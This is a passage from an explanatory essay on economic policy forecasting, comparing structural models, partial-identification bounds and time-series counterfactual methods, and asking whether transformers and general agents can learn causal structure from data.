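- **A random forest trained on the Mexican experiment.** It used many more facts about each child and family, and recommended payments for more children. Enrolment would have been one point higher than under the age-and-sex rule, but the result after costs was significantly worse.
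- **A static structural model.** This was a version of Todd and Wolpin's matching method, fitted to Moroccan families without the subsidy. It overstated the effects and did little better than paying for everyone.
- **A dynamic structural model,** fitted to the same Moroccan families. It recommended payments for almost nobody, which turned out to be nearly as good as the age-and-sex rule. The difference was not statistically significant.

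Liang cites this study as evidence that structural models give better recommendations in new places than black-box methods do, but only one of the two structural models did so, and the simplest method, which has no model of behaviour, did at least as well. Gechter and colleagues suggest that the forest had learned differences between children that were specific to the Mexican programme. They think the static model failed for a similar reason, because its estimate of how enrolment varies with income and wages was too flexible. Both explanations are as much a reason to prefer simple models as to prefer models based on economic theory.

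The forest and the structural models also differ in both model type and training data, since the forest was trained on data from Mexico and the structural models on data from Morocco. The comparison covers one pair of countries, and Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Forecasts made before the reform

A researcher who knows the outcome can keep adjusting a model until it matches it. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi ruled this out by publishing their forecasts of a Boston school reform in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before families made their choices. The reform changed which public schools each family could apply to. For a typical child in the younger of the two entry grades, it added three options, removed sixteen and kept nine.

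In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2018) used choice models related to the logit curve for loans to estimate from earlier applications how families weighed distance, school quality and other features. They compared these models with a rule of thumb that needed no estimation, which assumed that families prefer schools with better test results and, among schools in the same tier, the nearest. They report that the rule did as well as the choice models for one of the two grades.

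The main error was in forecasting who would apply. When Pathak and Shi gave the models the actual applicants, the choice models beat the rule, and refitting them to the new applications hardly improved their accuracy. This is good evidence that families' preferences stayed the same when the rules changed, as the structural approach assumes. But a city comparing plans in advance doesn't know who will apply. Boston was also a favourable case because the data were detailed, the change was mainly to the list of options, and the assignment system gave families no reason to hide their true preferences.

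The best-known earlier forecast of this kind concerned BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s. Before it opened, Daniel McFadden and colleagues surveyed commuters and estimated how they traded off time and cost among existing ways to travel. They could then treat the train as a new option with its own time and cost. In a 2001 lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden reported that they had forecast BART's share of commuting trips at 6.3 percent and that the actual share was 6.2 percent, though he admitted that such accuracy was partly luck. The official forecast, from a cruder model of total traffic between areas, had been 15 percent.

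In *Three Models of Retirement* (1992), Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise studied a large American firm that had offered some employees a temporary bonus for retiring early. They used data from before the offer to predict who would accept. Two of their models assumed that employees compare the value of retiring now with the value of waiting. Both predicted considerably better than the third, a probit, which is a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The more elaborate of the two decision models, which solved a full Bellman equation, did no better than the simpler one. The study shows an advantage for modelling the decision, but it doesn't test a flexible model, because the probit was a reduced form with few parameters.

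Forecasts of prices after mergers have a poorer record. A merger simulation estimates demand for the competing products, assumes how the firms set prices, and calculates the most profitable prices under joint ownership. Pathak and Shi cite a 2006 study by Craig Peters, which found that such simulations did not accurately predict ticket prices after airline mergers. A simulation of a merger between painkiller makers in Sweden was more accurate. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2016), Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven found that the merged firms raised their prices by about 40 percent, roughly as simulated, but that the simulation underestimated a competitor's response. Even a good demand model can give a bad price forecast if the firms' costs change or the firms compete differently than the modeller assumed.

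The most serious failure was in forecasting the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994. Economists had used models of whole economies, in which households and firms in every industry respond to lower tariffs. Timothy Kehoe compared three prominent models with later data in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA* (2005). The models had drastically underestimated the growth in trade and often failed to predict which industries it would affect most. Much of the growth was in products that the countries had hardly traded before. Models of this type usually take each product's share of imports from past data and assume that the share changes by a certain percentage when the product's price falls, so a share that starts at zero stays there however far the tariff falls.

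## How little structure can a policy question get by with?

The trade models that failed on NAFTA described whole economies, so they could go wrong in many ways. Most policy questions need less structure. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) explains Marschak's maxim, the principle behind the forecast of the Mexican school subsidy. Under this maxim, the analyst should identify only the combination of structural parameters that the decision depends on. That combination must stay the same under the new policy, but the analyst doesn't need to know each parameter in it.

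Suppose that young people go to college when the extra earnings they expect exceed the cost, and that a government wants to know how many more would enrol if those earnings rose by $1,000. In the records, tuition has varied but the earnings gain has not. Heckman points out that, because only the difference between gain and cost affects the choice, a $1,000 rise in the expected gain has the same effect on enrolment as a $1,000 cut in tuition. The analyst can therefore predict the effect from how enrolment responded to tuition, without knowing how much anyone expects to earn. This assumes that students treat the two sums alike. Students who can't borrow may not, since tuition is due now and the earnings come later.

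### Bounds without causal assumptions

Some questions have a partial answer with no assumption at all about what causes what. Take the coin records that fitted two opposite causal worlds. In half of the cases X is 1. Cases with X = 1 and Y = 1 make up 0.45 of the total, and cases with X = 0 and Y = 1 make up 0.05. Charles Manski showed in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) how to work out what such records imply about an effect. The first step is to split the unknown probability in two:

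P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, and Y would be 1 if X were 1)

The first part is 0.45. The second part covers the half of cases in which X was 0. The data don't show what Y would have been in those cases if X had been 1, so this part could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is 0.05 plus something between 0 and 0.5, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The effect of X is the first probability minus the second, which is at least 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and at most 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

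Without the records, the effect could have been anything from −1 to 1, so the records have halved the range. They always halve it when the treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no. The remaining range always includes zero, so passive records alone can't establish even the direction of an effect.

It might be plausible to assume monotone response, meaning that X never prevents Y. The 0.05 of cases that had Y = 1 without X would then also have had it with X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is at least 0.50. The 0.05 that had Y = 0 despite X would also have had it without X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is at most 0.50. With these two bounds, the effect can no longer be negative.

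Another possible assumption, about selection, is that if X were set to the same value for every case, the cases observed with X = 1 would be at least as prone to Y as the others. Setting X to 1 for all cases would then give a rate of Y no higher than the 0.9 seen among cases with X = 1, and setting X to 0 would give a rate no lower than the 0.1 seen among cases with X = 0.

| Added assumption | Chance of Y=1 if X is set to 1 | Chance of Y=1 if X is set to 0 | Effect of X |
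|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.55 | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| Monotone response | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.90 |
| Selection | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.55 | −0.10 to 0.80 |
| Monotone response and selection | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.80 |
| No confounding | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With both assumptions, the range runs from zero, the effect in World B, to 0.80, the effect in World A. Only the assumption of no confounding narrows it to one of these values.

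In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." He recommends reporting the widest range first and then showing how much each further assumption narrows it, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they find credible. Most published policy forecasts give a single number, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

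Real data can leave a very wide range of possible answers. In *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (1998), Manski and Daniel Nagin studied young offenders in Utah. Judges had sent 11 percent of them to residential confinement, and 77 percent of those reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the rest. Without assumptions, the data are consistent with any reoffending rate from 8 to 97 percent if judges had confined every offender, and from 53 to 64 percent if they had confined none.

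Two plausible assumptions about how judges choose sentences point to opposite conclusions about confinement. If judges give each offender the sentence less likely to lead to another crime, giving everyone the same sentence cannot bring the reoffending rate below the actual overall rate of 61 percent. The rate would be between 61 and 97 percent if everyone were confined and between 61 and 64 percent if nobody were, which makes confinement look harmful. If judges instead confine the offenders at highest risk, the ranges are 8 to 77 percent for confining everyone and 59 to 64 percent for confining nobody, so confinement might greatly reduce reoffending.

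A wide range of possible effects can still be enough for a decision. Suppose Y = 1 is desirable, X costs nothing, and an official must set X to 1 for everyone or for nobody. At worst, setting X to 1 lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.10, while setting it to 0 forgoes a gain of 0.90. An official who wants to minimize the largest possible loss, a criterion known as minimax regret, would set X to 1 without knowing whether it works.

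### A tax formula that needs one slope

Bounds use as little theory as possible. Raj Chetty's *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (2009) describes how to use theory to decide what to measure. For some policies, a few measurable quantities determine the effect on welfare across a family of economic models, so the analyst can estimate that effect without choosing among the models.

The classic example, from Arnold Harberger's work in the 1960s, is the loss that a tax causes beyond the revenue it raises. A hypothetical city taxes hotel rooms at $10 a night. Guests book 1,000 nights a month, and each extra dollar of tax would lower that by 20 nights. The city is considering raising the tax by ten cents.

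- Guests pay about $100 more a month.
- They book two fewer nights, so the city loses $20 of the tax it was collecting, and its revenue rises by only about $80.
- The guests who give up those two nights lose almost nothing, because a stay that ten cents can put off was barely worth its price.

The remaining $20 is a loss to guests that nobody receives. Per dollar of extra tax, with t for the tax and x for the number of nights,

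change in welfare = t · dx/dt = 10 × (−20) = −$200

The formula doesn't contain the guests' incomes, their tastes or the other things they might buy. Any of these could differ without changing the answer, provided the slope stayed at −20. The formula still relies on theory, because it assumes that guests choose what suits them best, that hotels don't change their own prices, and that no other tax or side effect matters. If guests overlook the tax until they check out, some will have booked stays that weren't worth the full price, and the formula gives the wrong loss.

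The usual objection to such formulas is that they hold only for small changes. Suppose the city wants to raise the tax from $10 to $50. Multiplying $200 by 40 gives a monthly loss of $8,000. But the loss from each further dollar grows with the tax, and the slope may change too. If demand is a straight line, bookings fall to 200 nights and the loss is $24,000. If each extra dollar instead removes about 2 percent of the remaining bookings, 449 nights are left and the loss is about $15,100. Both curves have the same slope at $10. For a large change, the analyst needs the slope at every tax level in between, which must come from data at those levels or from an assumed curve.

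### The people a policy persuades

A college subsidy can affect the earnings only of people who enrol because of it. Suppose 40 percent of young people would enrol without the subsidy and earn $10,000 a year more as a result of going to college. Another 10 percent would enrol only with the subsidy and would earn $2,000 a year more. The other 50 percent would not enrol either way and would gain nothing from college.

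The average effect of college over everyone is then $4,200, and the average among those who already attend is $10,000. Neither figure helps to judge the subsidy, which raises earnings by $2,000 for each new student, or $200 per young person. Heckman and Vytlacil call this last quantity the policy-relevant treatment effect. If a is the new policy and b the old one, it is

E(Yᵃ − Yᵇ)

where Yᵃ and Yᵇ are a person's outcomes under the two policies. The definition allows for people choosing whether to take part, which the average effect ignores. In the usual version, the analyst assumes that the policy changes the cost of taking part but not what anyone would earn with or without college. A national subsidy that produced enough graduates to push down their wages would violate this.

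An instrument such as distance to the nearest college may not give the right figure for a subsidy, because the people persuaded to enrol by a shorter journey may not be the ones a subsidy would persuade. Heckman and Vytlacil therefore use the instrument to estimate the average gain at each level of reluctance to enrol, which they call the marginal treatment effect. To forecast a policy's effect, the analyst weights these gains by how many people the policy would bring in at each level.

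A large policy may reach people who are more reluctant to enroll than anyone the instrument has led to enroll. A small policy affects only people who were already close to enrolling, and Heckman remarks in *What Does IV Estimate?* (2022) that many proposed reforms are incremental in this way. Researchers can estimate the average gain for these people under certain conditions if the instrument varies continuously, as distance does. For larger policies, Magne Mogstad, Andres Santos and Alexander Torgovitsky showed in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters* (2018) how to compute a range of possible effects instead of a single number.

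### From policy surprises to a new rule

McKay and Wolf (2023) prove in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, in a large family of economic models, the right kind of data can replace most of a model of how people make decisions, even when the policy rule changes. A rule change looks like the hardest case for using little structure, because the standard answer to the Lucas critique is a complete model of those decisions.

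In the rebate example, people spent twice the rebate they expected next year, but the records alone could not show this. Suppose the government had once announced an extra rebate of 10 for the following year, outside its usual rule. Spending would have risen by 20 at once, and an economist could have calculated the structural parameter directly from that rise. The announcement would also have distinguished between the three theories that fitted the old records equally well, since they predict rises of 20, 10 and 0.

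McKay and Wolf generalise this idea using two assumptions. The first is that policy affects people and firms only through the current and expected future path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. They must respond to high expected rates in the same way whether those rates come from a new rule or from an announced departure from the old one. The second is that the economy responds roughly linearly, so that doubling a policy change doubles its effects and the effects of two changes add up.

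To forecast how an oil shock would play out under a different interest-rate rule, the economist then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the paths of inflation and interest rates after an oil shock under the old rule.
2. Estimate how inflation responds to departures from that rule, both immediate ones and ones announced in advance.
3. Find the mix of departures, all made known at the start, that would make the new rule hold now and in every later period that people expect.
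4. Add the effects of this mix to the effects of the oil shock.

In an invented two-year example, a central bank raises its rate by half a point for each point of inflation under the old rule, and would raise it by a full point under the new one.

| | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
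| One-point rise in year 1 only | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| One-point rise in year 2, announced in year 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Oil shock under the new rule | +2.75 | +1.5 | +2.75 | +1.5 |

The first three rows come from data. Write s₁ for the size of the immediate departure and s₂ for the size of the announced one. The interest rate must equal inflation in both years:

2 + s₁ = 4 − s₁ − s₂

1 + s₂ = 2 − s₂

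The second equation gives s₂ = 0.5, and the first then gives s₁ = 0.75. Adding s₁ times the second row and s₂ times the third row to the first row gives the last row, which is the forecast. People who expect rates of 2.75 and then 1.5 behave the same way whichever rule produces those rates. The economist therefore doesn't need equations for households or firms, or knowledge of the old rule.

An earlier method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only immediate surprises. The economist imagines one surprise in year 1 that makes the new rule hold that year, and another in year 2. In the example, this gives inflation of 3 in year 1 instead of 2.75. The forecast is too high because people in year 1 still expect the central bank to return to its old rule, so the tougher policy of year 2 does not restrain prices in year 1. McKay and Wolf find the same kind of error in a simulated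 economy with many types of household. Adding one announced departure to the immediate one brought the forecast closer to the true outcome, and using departures at every horizon matched it exactly.

### When the assumptions fail

Many of the models that central banks and academic economists use satisfy both assumptions, including models with rich and poor households and some in which people forecast badly. Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve does not, because the policy rule also affects how sellers interpret a price rise. The same problem arises whenever people treat a rate rise as a sign that the central bank knows something they don't.

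Linearity limits the method to changes in how policy responds to economic fluctuations. McKay and Wolf warn against using it for a change in the inflation target, which would alter the level around which the economy fluctuates. If the new rule allows several outcomes, the method finds one but can't show that it would be the one to occur. The method also assumes, as Lucas did, that people understand the new rule.

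The economist can therefore answer a policy question here without a complete behavioural model, but still needs some weaker assumptions from outside the data. One is that people care only about the expected path of interest rates, which can't be established from data recorded under one policy rule. The economist also needs a causal assumption to pick out the departures from the rule. Christina and David Romer, for example, take the part of the Federal Reserve's rate changes that its own economic forecasts don't explain, and treat it as unrelated to anything else that was moving the economy.

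### How many surprises are enough?

The two-year example needed two kinds of departure. A realistic forecast over several years of quarterly data needs one kind for each quarter, and no country's history contains that many. McKay and Wolf instead choose the mix of available departures that comes closest to satisfying the new rule, and report how far it misses.

McKay and Wolf apply this to an American shock that makes investment goods more expensive, using two series of monetary surprises. Romer and Romer's surprises move interest rates briefly. Those of Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi, measured from jumps in financial markets around central-bank announcements, move rates more gradually. The two series were enough to approximate several policy rules closely, including one that targets total spending in the economy and a standard rule that responds to inflation and output. They could not closely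 approximate a rule that holds the interest rate fixed, because rates still fell considerably in the best approximation. McKay and Wolf attribute the successes partly to how quickly the shock fades, since a brief shock calls for only brief changes in interest rates.

In *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued that an economist with only one kind of surprise can still use Sims and Zha's method if the intervention is modest, meaning too small, compared with past surprises, to make people think that the rule has changed. In the example above, the first surprise is a full percentage point. That would not seem unusual if past surprises were typically that large, but if they were typically a quarter of a point, people would notice and their expectations would shift.

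By this standard, one more of the hotel's unannounced price cuts is a modest intervention, but a cut every night is not.

Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, similarly argues that surprises are credible over short periods and when the changes are moderate. The assumption that policy changes surprise people is least plausible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction, because a change of rule would look the same to an outside observer. In one application, Wang estimates that if the Federal Reserve had begun raising rates in November 2021 instead of February 2022, inflation would have been lower, but output would have fallen further and for longer. The longer the imagined change lasts, the harder it is to believe that it would have kept surprising people.

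### Where a model comes back in

McKay and Wolf had hoped that different series of monetary surprises would cover different horizons. But Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, review the evidence and find that nearly all the well-known series move interest rates for a fairly short time, even those that researchers built to capture announcements about the future. The data therefore show little about the effects of rate changes that last a long time or happen far in the future.

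In the two-year example, this means knowing the second row of the table but not the third. Caravello and colleagues fill the gap with structural models. They require each model to match the measured effects of short-lived rate changes, then use it only to extrapolate to longer ones. They don't have to model the shocks that hit the economy or the central bank's behavior, which are among the parts of structural models that critics trust least.

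The other input is a set of forecasts made under the old rule. *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2024) shows that good forecasts of this kind can replace knowledge of the underlying shocks. In the example, a forecast of inflation and interest rates would replace the row for the oil shock. The 2026 paper tests this on a simulated economy with seven kinds of shock. Forecasts based only on past interest rates, output and inflation had error variances at most about 10 percent larger than those of forecasts based on full information, and the resulting policy forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the truth. An analyst could use a flexible model for this step, since it requires only accurate forecasts under the rule that was in force.

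How much the structural model matters depends on the policy. Caravello and colleagues consider three questions:

- **Could the Federal Reserve have made the post-war economy more stable?** It could have reduced the swings in output substantially, with little effect on those in inflation.
- **What if interest rates could have gone below zero in the Great Recession?** A central bank that cared about both inflation and output would have cut them far below zero.
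- **What could it have done about inflation after the summer of 2021?** The answer depends on the model.

The first two questions mainly concern near-term interest rates, and the measured responses alone give nearly the same answers as the combined method. For the third, forecasts made at the time predicted lasting inflation, so the answer depends heavily on the effects of distant rate changes. In the standard models, the central bank could have lowered inflation at once by promising higher rates later, with little or no short-run loss of output, but in models where firms give little weight to the distant future when setting prices, the promise would have had almost no effect.

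Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived rate changes. In the two-year table, they differ on the −1, which is the effect on year 1 inflation when the central bank announces a rate rise for year 2. If the true figure is −0.2, year 1 inflation under the new rule is 2.95, close to the forecast from surprises alone. It made little difference whether the models included rich and poor households or a single typical one, although economists have put great effort into that distinction. The answer depends on the restriction on how people form expectations, which the available data can't yet test at long horizons.

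Even where the responses are identified, policymakers have only estimates of them. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare two ways of choosing a path for interest rates. The common "plug-in" method picks the path that would be best if the estimated responses were exact. A Bayesian method averages over the responses that are plausible given the data. In simulations based on American data, the Bayesian method had the lower expected loss in at least 95 percent of the cases they examined. The plug-in method's typical shortfall from the best possible policy was almost eight times the Bayesian method's when policy worked through surprises, and three times as large when the central bank announced its path.

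Kitagawa and Martinalli then applied both methods to the decision a policymaker faced at the start of 2006, using only data available by then. When policy worked through surprises, both methods recommended much higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve set. This would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, so the recommendation was far from modest, and people would probably have stopped being surprised. When the central bank announced its path instead, the Bayesian method recommended a moderate rise followed by cuts, while the plug-in path changed shape and sign.

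## Can a large model learn the structure from data?

In the methods described so far, a person supplies the structure, such as an economist's demand curve or an analyst's causal diagram. The strongest argument that flexible models don't need this help is that a large model, trained on enough different situations, could learn the structure itself. *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, a blog post on neural networks in economics, appeals to the "bitter lesson" from the history of AI, which is that general methods using a lot of computing power have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched further ahead beat programs that relied on grandmasters' rules of thumb.

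This reply accepts that a policy forecast needs structure and disputes only where the structure has to come from.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, including a network that diagnoses patients. The proof applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

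The two coin worlds can illustrate how the proof works. In World A, X influences Y, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In World B, a hidden coin influences both, X has no effect, and the same probability is 0.5. Suppose an agent bets on the value of Y, wins a dollar if it is right, and always hears in advance how someone is about to interfere with the system. An observer who sees only the bets can work out the effect of X:

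1. The observer announces a lottery. With probability q, someone will set Y to 0. Otherwise, someone will set X to 1.
2. The chance that Y equals 1 is then (1 − q) · P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).
3. The best bet is 1 if this chance is above one half and 0 if it is below.
4. The observer raises q from zero and notes where the agent changes its bet.

In World A, betting on 1 stops being the best choice once q exceeds 4/9, because 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. In World B, it stops being the best choice as soon as q is above zero. The effect of X can therefore be inferred from the agent's bets, even if the agent never states it. Richens and Everitt use many such lotteries to reconstruct the causal diagram and all its probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's payoff, including those the agent cannot see.

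The agent need not be perfect. If its expected winnings are always within five cents of the best possible, it may change its bet slightly too early or too late, and the observer in World A would infer a probability between 0.86 and 0.95. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small, so weak causal links may go undetected. In some exceptional cases, even perfect decisions do not reveal the model, for example when a variable changes how much the payoffs vary but not their average. Like the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem, these cases have measure zero.

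Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the correct causal model can work out the best decision after any such change. Learning to adapt to these changes is therefore equivalent to learning the causal model.

### What the theorem requires of the agent's experience

The theorem describes what a successful agent must know, but not how to train one. An agent trained only on passive records of X and Y cannot learn to bet well in both coin worlds, because the two worlds produce the same records but require different bets. At q = 0.2, for example, the agent should bet on 1 in World A and on 0 in World B. Richens and Everitt also conclude that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave unidentified, and so cannot learn to cope with the changes.

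The result implies that a system that gives good answers under many interventions must contain causal structure, whatever its design. But a person does not have to write that structure down if the training data contain enough information about it.

Data from several settings can reveal causal structure that data from one setting cannot. Suppose a model has to learn from hospital records whether a disease causes certain symptoms or the symptoms cause the disease. The records alone may fit either direction. Suppose the model also receives records of symptoms, without diagnoses, from a region where a vaccination campaign has made the disease rarer. The symptoms will be rarer there too if the disease causes them, but as common as before if they cause the disease. The model can learn the direction from these unlabelled data, but only because it was also given which variable the campaign had changed.

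The theorem applies only to an agent that performs well under every mixture of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which reset or shift a variable regardless of the values of the others. These include interventions on hidden variables, such as the coin in World B. An agent that performs well under fewer interventions may have learned only part of the causal model.

The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions and bets. A hotel's price affects how many guests come, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that sets prices. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to such agents, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

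### Agents that can reach many goals

A later theorem does cover agents that act on their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. They define a world model as the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent receives goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and must achieve each goal almost as often as the best possible agent.

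The proof again uses a choice between two options. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with some unknown probability. An observer asks the robot either to press a red button and then open the door at most k times in 100 pushes, or to press a green button and then open it more than k times. A capable robot presses the button for the likelier result. If it switches from green to red when k reaches about 70, the observer can infer that the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

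Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and let δ be the largest share of the best possible success rate that it gives up. The observer can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent that performs 10 percent below the optimum, this limit is 0.25 when n is 10 and 0.075 when n is 100. An agent that pursues longer goals must therefore have a more accurate world model. This requirement does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

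They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Since a is the agent's own action, P(s′ | s, a) describes the effect of an intervention. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the transition probabilities never change. If these assumptions held for a hotel's pricing agent, it could steer the hotel through any sequence of occupancy levels only if it knew how its prices affect bookings. But a hotel may not be able to observe demand, and its guests change their behaviour once they recognise a new pricing rule. The theorem could account for that change only if the state included what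 guests expect and the agent could see it.

Even when these assumptions hold, some causal relations remain unknown. Suppose restaurant takings and occupancy rise and fall together on the same night. The agent can plan its prices without knowing which causes which, because to meet its goals it only needs to forecast how both will respond to a price. It would need to know the causal direction to predict how closing the restaurant would affect occupancy. Many policy questions are about a changed environment, and Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to one requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

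### Orbits without gravity

Both theorems assume an agent that already succeeds at a wide range of tasks. Most networks learn to predict one kind of data and may do so very accurately without meeting either theorem's conditions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested this by training a transformer about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a simple formula that fitted its force predictions, they found a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

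The network could extend an orbit without learning Newton's law, since a planet's recent positions almost determine the next one. The law also answers questions about interventions, such as how the planets would move if their star's mass doubled. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* likens this difference to that between centuries of selective breeding and Gregor Mendel's discovery of the laws of inheritance.

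This evidence comes from one network and one way of examining it. The network may compute something equivalent to gravity in a form that further training on forces doesn't reveal. Other networks have learned more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even for positions outside the training data. One possible reason for the difference is that a network can continue an orbit by extending a curve, but has no comparable shortcut for finding legal moves in Othello.

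Learning to predict accurately can therefore lead a network to learn the underlying mechanism, but does not guarantee it. An economist with data from a real economy cannot easily check whether the network has learned the mechanism, because nobody knows the true one.

### A transformer in a New Keynesian economy

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by simulating an economy whose mechanism they know. Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas (2025), in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, used a New Keynesian model, a standard tool of central banks. The model links output, inflation and interest rates through the decisions of forward-looking firms and households, so Lucas's critique holds by construction. They trained a transformer on data simulated with many different parameter values and tested it on values it had not seen.

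Over 50 simulated periods, the transformer's forecasts nearly matched the economy's true path but slightly understated the largest swings. Gupta and Imas then tested how well it predicted the economy's response to a single shock, such as an unexpected change in interest rates. The transformer usually got the initial direction and the rough long-run size right, but in between, its predictions swung too far and sometimes changed sign. A linear reduced-form model of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the transformer's squared forecasting error and greatly overstated the effects of shocks.

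Readers of the post objected that the transformer had received the parameter values and the shocks as inputs. This matters because no economist can look up the true parameters of a real economy. In the rebate example, the spending slope was 2 × 0.9, the structural parameter times the share of each rebate that carries over. A network given both numbers, and many other such pairs, only has to learn to multiply them. An economist has to work out the 2 and cannot do so from the records of one policy regime.

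Gupta and Imas acknowledged the objection and ran a second test in which the transformer saw only the economic outcomes. They compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates hidden variables from noisy data and uses them to forecast. The transformer's squared error was substantially lower.

This answers only part of the objection. Gupta and Imas report forecasting errors for the second test, not responses to shocks, so we can't tell from it whether the transformer can predict a policy's effects without the parameters. The comparison is also easier than it sounds. In a linear economy with normally distributed shocks, a Kalman filter with the correct equations makes the best possible forecasts, so one that loses by a wide margin must be using the wrong equations.

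Gupta and Imas don't claim that the transformer could handle an extreme policy change, or that anyone could extract the economy's structure from it. The transformer also cannot measure how much a policy would help or hurt people, which a structural model can. Gupta and Imas still suggest that economists should grow more comfortable thinking of structure as "something which can be learned, rather than assumed".

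### When the theory writes the training data

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested five types of model on DSGE-Gym, a larger set of simulated economies. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which include the New Keynesian one, derive the path of a whole economy from the choices of households and firms, random shocks and a policy rule. The eight economies in DSGE-Gym range from a textbook model with 11 variables to a European Central Bank model with 230.

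Each model had to predict the next state of the economy from the present state and the coming shocks. All of them were trained on data with ordinary shocks and a single policy rule, and they predicted well under those conditions. When the shocks were five times larger than usual, errors grew to as much as about 40 times their previous level. The most flexible models, including the transformers, generally did worst.

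Xu then trained the same models on an equally large sample generated from the theory under a range of policies and shock sizes. The table gives the errors under a new policy for two of the five types, scaled by how much the economy's variables normally vary.

| New policy | Transformer, old policy only | Transformer, range of policies | Linear model, old policy only | Linear model, range of policies |
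|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 | 5.68 | 0.02 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 | 6.69 | 0.11 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 | 18.88 | 0.03 |
| Interest rates respond more to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Taxes and spending respond more to public debt | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
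| Interest rates respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Interest rates respond more to inflation (230 variables) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Xu summarizes the improvement as 10 to 280 times in some economies, and the linear model's error in the economy with cheaper firms fell by a factor of about 670. These large gains come from the first four rows, where the new policy moves the economy to levels it had not reached before. The number of firms, for example, rises from about 8.7 to 12.4. In the other four rows, the economy stays close to its old range, the errors are small from the start, and the transformer improves little or gets worse. The largest failures in this test are therefore mainly cases of missing support.

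The test policies also lie within the range of policies in the wider training data. As Xu makes clear, the test measures how much a model gains when a theory supplies examples missing from the historical data, not how well the model extrapolates to kinds of policy absent from its training. After the wider training, the linear model was more accurate than the transformer under all eight new policies, so the improvement comes more from the range of the data than from the model's flexibility. Xu has not yet tested whether a cruder way of generating varied data would work as well as an economic theory.

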